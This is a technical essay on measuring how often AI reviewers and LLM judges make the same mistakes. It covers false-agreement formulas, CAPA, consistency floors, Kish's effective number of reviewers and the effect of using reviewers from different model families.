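Accurate reviewers rarely fail together, so a test large enough to measure each reviewer's accuracy may be too small to measure how often their errors overlap. Suppose two reviewers judge 100 false claims and both accept the same four. The estimated joint error rate is 4%, but the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1% to 9.9%. If each reviewer accepts 10% of false claims, the joint rate would be 1% if their errors were independent and 10% if their errors were identical. The interval barely excludes both values. With three joint acceptances instead of four, it would run from 0.6% to 8.5% and would no longer exclude independence.

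If two reviewers jointly accept none of 100 false claims, they may still sometimes make the same mistake, because the 95% confidence interval for their joint acceptance rate extends up to 3.6%.

A useful benchmark is the cutoff of 20 shared errors that *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applied when testing ways to find such errors. To expect 20, an organizer would need about 540 false claims if the joint rate is 3.7%, and 2,000 if it is 1%. Few existing tests of proof reviewers are close to this size. The set in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* had ten invalid proofs, which is enough to reveal a shared mistake but too few to estimate how common shared mistakes are, because one joint acceptance among ten is compatible with any rate from 0.3% to 44.5%.

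These intervals are also accurate only if the claims are unrelated. Errors in the same paper are related because a reviewer who misunderstands the paper may miss them all. Zubeldia and colleagues therefore resampled whole papers, not single errors, to calculate their uncertainty.

### The false agreement formula

The calculation uses two columns of numbers, one for reviewer A and one for reviewer B, with a row for each false claim. An entry is 1 if the reviewer accepted the claim and 0 if the reviewer rejected it. The average of A's column is A's false acceptance rate, p1, and the average of B's is p2. Multiplying the columns row by row gives 1 only where both reviewers accepted the claim, so the average product is the rate of false agreement.

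The covariance of two columns is the average of their products minus the product of their averages, which here is false agreement − p1·p2. Dividing this by the two standard deviations gives the error correlation, ρ (rho). A column of ones and zeros with average p has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), so

ρ = (false agreement − p1·p2) / √(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2)),

and solving for false agreement gives

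false agreement = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2)).

The term p1·p2 is what independent reviewers would produce, and the rest is the extra overlap.

In the running example, each reviewer accepts 10% of false claims and rejects 10% of true ones. Let their errors have a correlation of 0.3, on false claims and on true claims alike. Then

false agreement = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.01 + 0.027 = 3.7%.

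Both reviewers now approve 185 of the 5,000 false claims, compared with 50 if their errors were independent. When A wrongly accepts a claim, B rejects it 1 − 0.037/0.1 = 63% of the time, down from 90%.

To calculate the reader's confidence after two approvals, we also need the chance that both reviewers accept a true claim. By the same formula, both wrongly reject a true claim 3.7% of the time. At least one rejects it 10% + 10% − 3.7% = 16.3% of the time, so both accept it 83.7% of the time. Two approvals therefore multiply the odds that the claim is true by 0.837/0.037, or about 22.6. If half of all claims are true, the reader's confidence is 22.6/23.6 = 95.8%, compared with 98.8% for independent reviewers. A's approval still multiplies the odds by 9, but B's multiplies them by only about 2.5 more.

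| Error correlation | False agreement | A's wrong acceptances that B exposes | Confidence after two approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% | 98.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 81% | 97.7% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% | 95.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% | 94.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles false agreement. The effect is proportionally larger for more accurate reviewers. If each accepts only 1% of false claims, a correlation of 0.3 raises false agreement about 31-fold, from 0.01% to 0.31%. The absolute risk is still small, but multiplying the two error rates would greatly underestimate it.

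Errors can correlate simply because some claims are harder than others. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this with a false acceptance rate that varies from claim to claim. Suppose that one false claim in ten is hard, that each reviewer accepts hard false claims 59% of the time and the others 4.5% of the time, and that on any particular claim the two verdicts are independent. Each reviewer accepts about 10% of false claims overall, and both accept

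0.1 × 0.59² + 0.9 × 0.045² = 3.7%,

exactly as if their errors had a correlation of 0.3. But a test made up only of the easier claims would find no correlation and a false agreement rate of 0.2%. The correlation therefore belongs to a pair of reviewers and a set of claims, and a figure from an easy test can't be carried over to hard papers. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that shared difficulty is also why choosing models from different families barely reduced false agreement in their experiments.

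Someone who knows the two false acceptance rates but not the correlation can still put limits on false agreement:

max(0, p1 + p2 − 1) ≤ false agreement ≤ min(p1, p2).

These are the Fréchet bounds. The upper limit holds because the false claims that both reviewers accept cannot outnumber those the stricter one accepts. The lower limit matters only when the reviewers are so lenient that their acceptance rates for false claims add up to more than 100%. If A accepts 70% of false claims and B accepts 60%, at least 30% must be accepted by both. When Gorbett and colleagues asked open-weight models directly whether claims were true, the models answered "yes" so often that the lower limit was above zero for just over half of the pairs.

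For good reviewers, the limits on how often both accept the same false claim are usually too far apart to help much. If one reviewer accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%, both would accept 0.5% if their errors were independent, but they could both accept as many as 5%. Only testing both reviewers on the same claims can narrow this tenfold difference.

Unequal error rates also make the correlation harder to interpret. In that last case it cannot exceed 0.69, because A makes mistakes that the stricter B does not. At 0.69, A shares every one of B's mistakes, although the figure could suggest that a third of them are B's alone. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also report the correlation as a fraction of the highest value that the two error rates allow.

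A second reviewer whose errors are less correlated with A's can still be a worse choice if that reviewer accepts too many false claims. A reviewer whose errors are unrelated to A's, but who accepts 40% of false claims, produces false agreement on 4% of them. That is slightly worse than the 3.7% from the correlated reviewer who accepts 10%.

### What other measures of similarity leave out

Published comparisons of models seldom report false agreement. They use several other measures, and the same pair of reviewers can look nearly independent on one and closely related on another.

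Raw agreement, the share of claims on which two reviewers give the same verdict, rises with accuracy alone, as the earlier section explained. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for comparing human raters, looks like a remedy because it subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The problem is that kappa calculates chance agreement only from how often each reviewer accepts and rejects, regardless of whether the verdicts are right. In the running example each reviewer accepts half of all claims, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%. Two reviewers with independent errors agree on 82% of claims, so their kappa is (0.82 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.64, which researchers would commonly describe as substantial agreement. The reviewers agree because both can usually tell true claims from false ones. Kappa is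 a sensible measure of whether two graders apply a standard consistently, but it can't show whether they agree because they share knowledge or because they make the same mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, the average rate was 60%, where random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, it was 42%, against 13% by chance.

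Random choice is a crude baseline, though, because models favor some answer options over others. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that two GPT-4.1 models chose option D only about 15% of the time, even after the options were shuffled. Two models that both avoid D will agree more often than random guessers, whatever the question is about. Ding therefore compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models using a baseline that keeps each model's own distribution of wrong answers. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models chose the same wrong answer 67%, 71% and 50% of the time, against baselines of 31%, 38% and 27%, so shared preferences among answer options explain little of the overlap. But the comparisons rest on only 15, 14 and 12 questions, the 50% result is not statistically significant, and a few questions may have the wrong answer marked as correct.

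The rate of identical wrong answers doesn't measure how often both models are wrong. It is also useless for yes-or-no verdicts, because two reviewers who are both wrong always give the same answer. Comparing wrong answers could still help with written reviews. If two reviewers reject a valid proof and both describe the same nonexistent gap, they have probably made the same mistake.

Goel and colleagues designed their measure, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), to correct for accuracy, distinguish between different wrong answers, and use the probabilities that models assign to answers. Goel and colleagues define it as

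CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the observed agreement. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to an option, add up the products over all options, and then average over the questions:

c_obs = average over questions of Σ q1(option) × q2(option).

This is how often the models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The expected agreement, c_exp, depends on a1 and a2, the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option:

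c_exp = a1·a2 + (1 − a1)(1 − a2) × average of 1/(number of options − 1).

The product a1·a2 is the chance that both models are right. The remaining term is the chance that both are wrong and choose the same wrong option, assuming independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is 0 when two models agree as often as expected from their accuracies, positive when they agree more often, and negative when they agree less often. Because CAPA uses probabilities, it treats a model that is 51% sure of "yes" and one that is 49% sure as nearly alike, even though they give opposite verdicts.

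AI reviews usually give one of two possible answers without probabilities, and in that case CAPA reduces to an older measure called error consistency. Then c_obs is the share of claims on which both reviewers are right or both are wrong. In the running example with a correlation of 0.3, that share is 87.4% and c_exp is 82%, so CAPA is (0.874 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.3, the same as the error correlation.

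| Measure | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 | Perfect copies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 82% | 87.4% | 100% | Rises with accuracy |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.64 | 0.75 | 1 | Mixes shared knowledge with shared mistakes |
| Identical wrong answers | 100% | 100% | 100% | Needs more than two possible answers |
| CAPA | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | Mixes wrong acceptances with wrong rejections |
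| False agreement | 1% | 3.7% | 10% | Needs many claims known to be false |

CAPA is the best general measure of similarity in this list, but it combines agreement on true and false claims, which is a weakness for verification. If the reviewers' errors in the example instead had a correlation of 0.6 on false claims and 0 on true ones, they would agree on 92.8% of false claims and 82% of true ones. The average would be 87.4%, so CAPA would still be 0.3. But false agreement would rise from 3.7% to 6.4%, and confidence after two approvals would fall from 95.8% to 92.7%. Anyone judging what two approvals are worth should therefore ask for the false agreement rate, along with each reviewer's acceptance rates for true and false claims.

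### What can be measured without knowing the truth

Measuring shared mistakes requires an answer key, which a new theorem doesn't have. Disagreement still reveals errors without a key, because when one reviewer accepts a claim and another rejects it, one of them must be wrong. Shared mistakes are harder to find because they look the same as correct agreement.

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared mistakes. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and ask each reviewer about both separately. For example, one pair consists of the statements "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A reviewer that accepts both statements has accepted a false one, and we know this without checking which one is false. If two reviewers both accept both statements, they have accepted the same false one. The share of pairs on which this happens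 is called the consistency floor, and the rate of false agreement cannot be lower.

In their example, two reviewers judge 100 pairs and both accept the false statement in ten of them, so false agreement is 10%. In six of those ten, both reviewers also accept the true statement, so the consistency floor is 6%. Anyone can count these six without an answer key, because accepting both statements is inconsistent. In the other four, both reviewers accept the false statement, "larger", and reject the true one, "smaller", so their answers are consistent but wrong.

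No refinement of the method would find those four, because the same verdicts are consistent with either a shared mistake or a shared success. If the labels on one pair were swapped, so that the statement everyone took to be false was the true one, the verdicts would stay the same but the shared mistake would become a shared success. The matching upper limit is the share of pairs in which both reviewers accept at least one statement in common, but it is nearly useless. For the models' direct answers, its typical value was between 71% and 94%, depending on the dataset, while actual false agreement was between 2% and 33%.

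The share of false agreement that the floor detects depends on what sort of mistakes the reviewers make. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models. In the models' direct answers, the floor accounted for 71% to 98% of false agreement, but much of this came from the models' habit of answering "yes" to everything, including both halves of a pair. After the researchers adjusted the cutoff for a "yes" to remove most of that bias, the range fell to 30% to 78%. A reviewer that reliably notices contradictions, which is the kind people most want to use, will almost never accept both statements, so its floor will be close to zero however many mistakes it shares with others. A floor of zero therefore doesn't show that two reviewers rarely make the same mistakes, although a floor of 6% is evidence that they do share some.

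The two statements in a pair also have to contradict each other. "Some primes are odd" and "some primes are even" are both true, so a reviewer that accepts both has made no mistake, and counting the pair would make the floor too high. The models in these experiments judged short factual statements and claims about passages of text. For proofs, the natural version would be to give reviewers a purported proof of a statement and a purported proof of its negation. If two reviewers each accept both proofs, they share at least one mistake, even if nobody knows whether the statement is true.

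An older approach estimates error rates from patterns of agreement alone. The best-known method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, assumes that reviewers' errors are independent given the truth, so it rules out the correlation being measured here. If several reviewers accept the same false claim, the method tends to treat their agreement as evidence that the claim is true, and so underestimates how often they are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues used it to estimate an upper limit on false agreement. For claims about whether a film review was positive, actual false agreement exceeded this limit in about two-thirds of the model pairs.

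Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a more general result for reviewers who give scores. Leaving aside each reviewer's fixed leniency, write each score as

score = true quality + that reviewer's error.

Adding any amount to the true quality and subtracting the same amount from every reviewer's error leaves all the scores unchanged. If three reviewers give a proof 8, 8 and 9 out of 10, its quality could be 8 with errors of 0, 0 and 1, or 3 with errors of 5, 5 and 6. We can't distinguish these cases from the scores alone, even if we add more reviewers who share the error. The differences between scores reveal only the part of the error that the reviewers don't share. Detecting the shared part requires either outside evidence of quality or further assumptions about how the errors arise.

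Afrin and Shihab show that random mistakes in the outside evidence look exactly like an error shared by every reviewer, because they make every reviewer appear wrong in the same places. Two sources of evidence can correct for this if their mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the reviewers'. The correction worked almost perfectly in a simulation, but real sources are harder to use. When Afrin and Shihab used two AI judges from different model families as the outside evidence, the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on school-level mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The negative correlation means that at least one judge must have been a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts.

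A test with seeded errors has the same weakness if some of the errors are harmless. Suppose that 2% of the supposedly false claims are in fact true, perhaps because the altered condition was never needed in the proof. Two independent reviewers from the running example will both accept such a claim 81% of the time, and they will be right to. The organizer would then measure false agreement as

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 81% = 2.6%

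when it is really 1%, and would calculate an error correlation of 0.12 for reviewers whose errors are unrelated. Litvak did not check all 100 planted errors by hand and admits to some unease about it. An organizer with little expert time should spend it on the claims that both reviewers accepted. In a test with 1,000 supposedly false claims there would be about 26 of these, and 16 of them would turn out to be true.

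## Working out how many independent opinions a panel is worth

A panel of nine reviewers contains 36 pairs, each with its own error correlation. Researchers usually condense these correlations into one figure, the effective number of reviewers, which is the number of independent reviewers that would provide as much information as the panel. This figure is useful for identifying panels that are mostly redundant, but it does not show how often the whole panel accepts the same false claim. Readers need to know that rate to interpret a unanimous approval, so an organizer should measure it separately.

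### Kish's formula and its ceiling

The usual formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish, who studied surveys in which people from the same neighborhood tend to give similar answers. For k reviewers whose errors have a mean correlation of ρ over all pairs,

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ).

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gets there from the variance of an average. If every reviewer's error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average of k errors has variance

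σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

If k reviewers' errors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the average error has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k). The average of m independent errors has variance σ²/m. Setting these variances equal and solving for m gives Kish's formula for the effective number of reviewers, m = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). Adding reviewers shrinks only the (1 − ρ)/k term. The ρ term comes from mistakes the reviewers share and does not change, so the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ.

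| Mean error correlation | 3 reviewers | 9 reviewers | 30 reviewers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The bottom row is roughly what an organizer gets by running one model several times. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had models repeatedly choose the better of two AI answers. The errors of repeated runs correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By Kish's formula, three runs of a Qwen3 model are worth about 1.03 independent reviewers, and three runs of a MiniMax model about 1.3.

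The mean correlation can be low even when some reviewers are near-copies of each other. The largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, a square table with a row and a column for each reviewer and ones on the diagonal, can help detect such a cluster. This eigenvalue, λmax, measures how much of the panel's error follows a single common pattern. It is 1 if all the errors are uncorrelated and k if all the reviewers are copies, so k/λmax is another estimate of the effective number. The two estimates are equal when every pair has the same correlation.

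Suppose that five of nine reviewers are perfect copies of one another and the other four are independent. Ten of the 36 pairs then have a correlation of 1 and the rest have 0, so the mean is 0.28. Kish's formula gives 2.8 and the eigenvalue version gives 9/5 = 1.8. Both are below five, the number of distinct opinions, because the five copies always outvote the other four in a plain vote. If the organizer counted the copies as one reviewer, both estimates would rise to five.

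### Nine models worth about two votes

Kohli's panel, whose unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, had a mean error correlation of 0.391. Kish's formula gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18,

with a 95% confidence interval from 2.07 to 2.31. The eigenvalue version gives 2.16, so one tight cluster does not explain the result. The correlations of individual pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Five models already supplied 1.96 effective votes on average, and at this mean correlation no number of additional models could bring the total above 2.6.

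The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 sentence pairs. To estimate how independent voters would have done, Kohli measured how often each model mistook each answer for each of the others, separately for sentence pairs on which people disagreed a little, somewhat or a lot. Kohli then simulated votes with those error rates but no other connection between the models, and the simulated majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 sentence pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if they erred independently.

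Kohli repeated the measurement on two more sets of language questions and on RewardBench, a test in which models pick the better of two AI answers.

| Test | Effective number | Majority of nine | Best single model | Predicted for independent voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main set of sentence pairs | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Second set of sentence pairs | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
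| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Rewording the question, reversing the order of the answers or making the models' output more random barely changed the effective number, which stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. When Kohli asked the models to reason step by step, it fell to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

A much larger panel did no better. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) asked 32 models questions from the same three language collections and got effective numbers of 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00.

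A panel that does worse than its best member can still be useful, because identifying that member takes a test with known answers. A panel with a low effective number of votes can also beat all its members. *SynthAVE* (2026), which is about labeling products for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts that were worth about 2.6 votes, and the panel outperformed every one of them. Whether a majority beats its best member depends heavily on how good the other members are. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tried all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models. On a hard test, the majority scored on average ten percentage points below the trio's best member, because weaker models outvoted it.

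If a panel accepts a claim only when every reviewer approves it, adding a weak reviewer cannot make the panel accept more false claims but may make it reject more true ones.

### Whether ambiguous questions explain the result

Kohli's main test counts the most common answer among 100 people as correct, and Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree. Of the 51 pairs that all nine models got wrong, 36 were in the third of the sample with the most human disagreement. On 22 of them, no answer had the support of half the people, and on average 35% of people agreed with the models. The models also shared a tendency to answer "contradiction" where people did not, which accounted for about half of these failures. Some of this comes from a different convention about what counts as a contradiction, which is not much like missing a gap in a proof.

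Ambiguity explains only a small part of the correlation, though. On the 179 sentence pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. Kohli also shuffled each model's errors among sentence pairs with similar levels of human disagreement, which removes every other connection between the models. The mean correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.06. And by Kohli's estimate, ten people drawn at random would be worth 5.8 independent votes on the same questions, even though ambiguity affects people too. (People do have an advantage here, since their own majority defines the right answer.)

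The 22-point shortfall in accuracy depends more on the benchmark than the effective number does. On RewardBench, which has fixed answers, the effective number was even lower, but the shortfall was 6.8 points because accurate models have less room to fall short. Anyone applying Kohli's work to mathematics should therefore expect substantial correlation between reviewers, but should not assume that the effective number will be 2.18, let alone that the shortfall will be 22 points.

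### Cleverer ways to count the votes

Weighting the votes differently might recover any information that a plain majority wastes. Kohli tested three ways of doing this. The Dawid–Skene method, which assumes independent errors, scored 70.7% on the main test, slightly worse than a plain majority. Weighting each model by its accuracy scored 72.2%. A method that investors use to spread risk, which gives less weight to models whose errors overlap with those of other models, scored 72.4%. This third method closed a fifth of the gap to independent voting on RewardBench, but reduced accuracy from 88.7% to 86.2% on the explanation test. The last two methods produced these results even though they used correct answers to set the weights.

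Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from such a panel goes too far. Kish's formula describes a plain average, which discards any information in the pattern of agreement. Suppose each reviewer accepts half of the true claims and half of the false ones, so that a single reviewer's verdict is useless. If the reviewers nearly always agree on true claims but split on false ones, the amount of agreement identifies the true claims, even when every reviewer rejects them.

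*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) presents a method that uses such patterns. It estimates how strongly each pair of reviewers tends to agree, separately for each of the two possible true answers, and needs no answer key. With six models, it beat a weighted majority on all three tasks tested: 90% to 82% at judging whether a passage answers a question, 79% to 72% at spotting toxic comments, and 68% to 61% at spotting faulty summaries. It had 1,000 to 3,000 unlabeled examples to learn from in each task. A platform may have that many, but someone with a single theorem to check does not.

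Other methods protect against a reviewer that breaks down. In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) note that software may record a garbled answer as a score of zero, which lowers the panel's average. They replace the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. This median stays reasonable as long as fewer than half the reviewers go wrong, but it doesn't protect against a mistake that most of the panel makes.

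If all three reviewers approved a paper, these methods could change only how confident a reader should be in the verdict, since any sensible weighting of three approvals is an approval.

Changing the panel's members looks more promising. In panels of five and seven, Li and colleagues replaced one or two of the most accurate models with models ranked 15th to 32nd out of 32, chosen to reduce overlap. A measure of the panel's diversity rose by 25% to 56%, and accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, select models without an answer key. They compress pairs of models' replies to open-ended prompts and treat models as different if their replies compress poorly together. Five-model panels chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable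 panels. These gains are modest but require no extra reviews.

### The rate at which every model fails

Chen argues that people who combine models should look at a different number, the share β of questions that every model gets wrong. A majority vote, or a program that picks the best model for each question, always returns an answer that some model gave, so it is wrong whenever every model is wrong. No such method can be right on more than 1 − β of the questions.

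For a review panel, the equivalent of β is the share of false claims that every reviewer accepts. No voting rule will stop those claims. If all reviewers must approve a claim for it to pass, this share equals the panel's false acceptance rate.

Chen measured β on several tests. The effective numbers in the table come from putting Chen's mean correlations into Kish's formula.

| Test | Models | Mean error correlation | Effective number | Questions every model got wrong |
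|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 67 | 0.53 | 1.9 | 17 of 330 (5.2%) |
| Hard programming problems | 18 | 0.27 | 3.2 | 5 of 63 (7.9%) |
| GPQA (graduate-level science, multiple choice) | 52 | 0.25 | 3.8 | 0 of 130 |

On MATH-500, the best single model scored 83.6%, and a perfect way of choosing among all 67 models could have added only 11 points. The programming and science tests have almost the same mean correlation, but the models all failed together on one in 13 programming problems and on none of the science questions.

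The comparison is rough because the panels differ in size and accuracy, but Chen found one clear reason for the difference. With 52 models and a few options per question, at least one model usually picks the right option, if only by luck. When Chen gave 18 models 79 of the science questions without the options, all 18 failed on ten of them (12.7%). A panel of other models graded the answers, and under the most lenient grading all 18 failed on three of the 79.

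Accept-or-reject verdicts are even easier to get right by luck, which is another reason to count only objections that identify the real flaw.

Chen's 5.2% is probably too high for current models, because Chen left out models that reason at length before answering. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that its reasoning model R1 solved 97.3% of MATH-500, so it missed about 14 of the 500 problems and would have solved at least three of the 17 behind Chen's figure. Because it rests on so few problems, the figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0% to 8.1%. Chen's models were solving problems rather than reviewing solutions. The general point does not depend on the exact rate.

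### Three reviewers with the same correlations

Chen also proves that for three or more models, pairwise correlations do not determine how often they all fail. In the running example, three reviewers each accept 10% of false claims and reject 10% of true ones, and every pair has an error correlation of 0.3. Any two therefore both accept 3.7% of false claims, and the effective number is 3/1.6 = 1.9. The share of false claims that all three accept could still be anywhere from 0%, if the third reviewer rejects every one that the first two accept, to 3.7%, if it rejects none of them.

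More realistic assumptions narrow the range. Suppose that on 30% of claims something forces the reviewers to give identical verdicts, such as a prompt that tells all of them to skip the appendix, and that on the rest they judge independently. All three accept a false claim with probability

0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1³ = 3.1%.

Alternatively, the correlation might arise because some claims are more deceptive than others, as in the earlier example with hard and easy claims. Instead of two levels of difficulty, the beta-binomial model draws each false claim's probability of fooling a reviewer from a beta distribution. With s = 1/0.3 − 1 = 2.33 and a = 0.1 × s = 0.233, all three accept a false claim with probability

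a(a + 1)(a + 2) / (s(s + 1)(s + 2)) = 1.9%.

Independent reviewers would do so 0.1% of the time. For a reader's confidence we also need the chance that all three accept a true claim, which is 78.0% with occasional identical verdicts and 79.2% in the beta-binomial model. If half of all claims are true, the results are:

| Source of the correlation | All three accept a false claim | Confidence after two approvals | After three | After ten |
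|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (independent errors) | 0.1% | 98.8% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| Some claims are more deceptive (beta-binomial) | 1.9% | 95.8% | 97.6% | 99.7% |
| Occasional identical verdicts | 3.1% | 95.8% | 96.2% | 94.5% |

If something occasionally makes all the reviewers give the same verdict, the third approval raises confidence by only 0.4 points, and ten unanimous approvals are worth less than two. Ten independent reviewers who each wrongly reject a tenth of true claims would all approve a true claim only about a third of the time. When all ten approve, it therefore becomes quite likely that something made their verdicts match, in which case they count as one reviewer.

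The effective number also can't be used as a count of approvals, because Kish's formula describes the variance of an average, not the probability of unanimous approval. One approval multiplies the odds by 9, so counting 1.9 approvals would multiply them by about 9^1.9. The resulting confidence of 98.4% is too high under either assumption about the correlation.

Real panels probably fall somewhere between the two models. For repeated runs of one model, Yang and colleagues found that the beta-binomial model predicted the accuracy of a majority vote to within about one percentage point, whereas assuming independence typically gave errors of eight or nine points. In Chen's large pool, however, all the models failed together on MATH-500 at a rate of 5.2%, while a standard model that assumes smoothly varying difficulty, fitted to the pairwise correlations, predicted 2.1%. The gap grew steadily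 with the number of models, from none for pairs to a factor of 2.5 for all 67. A panel of three may therefore be closer to the beta-binomial figure, unless its reviewers share a prompt or a sponsor that makes identical verdicts more likely.

### What to report

An organizer should publish the joint failure rate alongside the effective number, giving both the number of false claims the panel judged and the number that every reviewer accepted. Measuring the joint failure rate takes a larger test than estimating the effective number. Kohli's effective number stabilized after 200 to 300 questions, partly because the models were wrong about a third of the time. Distinguishing a joint failure rate of 3.1% from one of 1.9% takes about 1,000 false claims, since with 100 the expected numbers of joint failures are about three and two.

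The organizer should also name the formula behind the effective number, because a sponsor who wants a panel to look diverse can pick the version that gives the highest value. Li and colleagues got values from 2.0 to 6.5 for the same 32 models. Kish's formula gave about 2, while the participation ratio gave 3.5 to 4.4 for the same right-or-wrong verdicts. The participation ratio is the square of the sum of all the eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. This is equivalent to replacing the mean correlation in Kish's formula with the mean squared correlation, which is smaller and so gives a higher value. The values rose as high as 6.5 when Li and colleagues compared the models' answers with the full spread of human answers instead of the majority answer.

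A good report on the three reviewers in the example could be one sentence: "The panel's effective number is 1.9 (Kish), and the reviewers unanimously accepted 31 of 1,000 false claims and 780 of 1,000 true ones." A reader who knows nothing about correlations can calculate from the two counts that unanimous approval multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 780/31, or about 25.

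## Whether reviewers from different model families make different mistakes

Few people who organize a panel have 1,000 false claims to test it on, so most follow a rule of thumb and pick reviewers from different developers, hoping that they will overlook different things. In the two studies that compare error correlations directly, using different model families lowers the correlation by only 0.02 to 0.10, and choosing a more accurate reviewer usually helps more. The rule of thumb is more useful for keeping a model from reviewing work that its own family wrote.

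### Why models share mistakes

A developer trains a base model on text, then turns it into several products through post-training, which is further training on examples and ratings of good answers. If the base model has learned a false version of a lemma, every product built on it will probably have it too. Kim and colleagues found that two of Meta's models, Llama 3.1 70B and a Llama 3.2 model that can also process images, chose the same wrong option on 97% of the questions both got wrong.

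Models from rival developers also have a lot in common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that this comes from overlapping internet text, similar post-training and the transformer design that nearly all of them use. Developers also aim at the same benchmarks and train on one another's outputs. For example, DeepSeek made six smaller models by further training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on answers from its reasoning model R1, and released them alongside R1. A reviewer running on one of these has DeepSeek's name but combines another company's base model with R1's patterns of reasoning.

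Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that better models' tendency to make similar mistakes was stronger among models post-trained to follow instructions. The same analysis suggested that switching to a different architecture, Mamba, may not be enough to make models diverse. This is weak evidence that data and training methods matter more than architecture.

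Some figures for shared error across developers overstate how often their models make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, where the error is the predicted probability minus the outcome. Two excellent forecasters who both give an event a 10% chance will both be off by 0.9 if it happens, though neither made a mistake. Some of that correlation therefore comes from unpredictable outcomes rather than shared mistakes. This can't happen with a proof, because its validity doesn't depend on chance.

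Product names can hide a shared base model. Kim and colleagues found a possible example in Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3. Both models were wrong on about 3,100 of 14,042 questions (22%), and they chose the same wrong option on all but about four of those (99.87%). Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models. The overlap doesn't prove a common origin, but an organizer should count two such reviewers as one whatever the reason. The organizer could find the overlap without the developers' help by giving both models a few hundred hard questions.

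### How much depends on the developer and how much on accuracy

Kim and colleagues averaged over all pairs to get their rates of identical wrong answers, 60% on one leaderboard and 42% on the other. To see which pairs overlap most, they ran a regression, which estimates how much each feature of a pair adds to the overlap when the other features stay fixed.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard (349 models) | HELM leaderboard (71 models) |
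|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, for models of average accuracy from different developers | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Added if the developer is the same | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added if the base architecture is the same | 7.6 points | no data |
| Added if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

On the first leaderboard, having the same developer and architecture matters more to how correlated two models' errors are than accuracy does. On the second, accuracy matters about six times as much as having the same developer. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions, using 1,800 résumé-job pairs. The models' deviations from human ratings were also highly correlated, and having the same developer made no clear difference.

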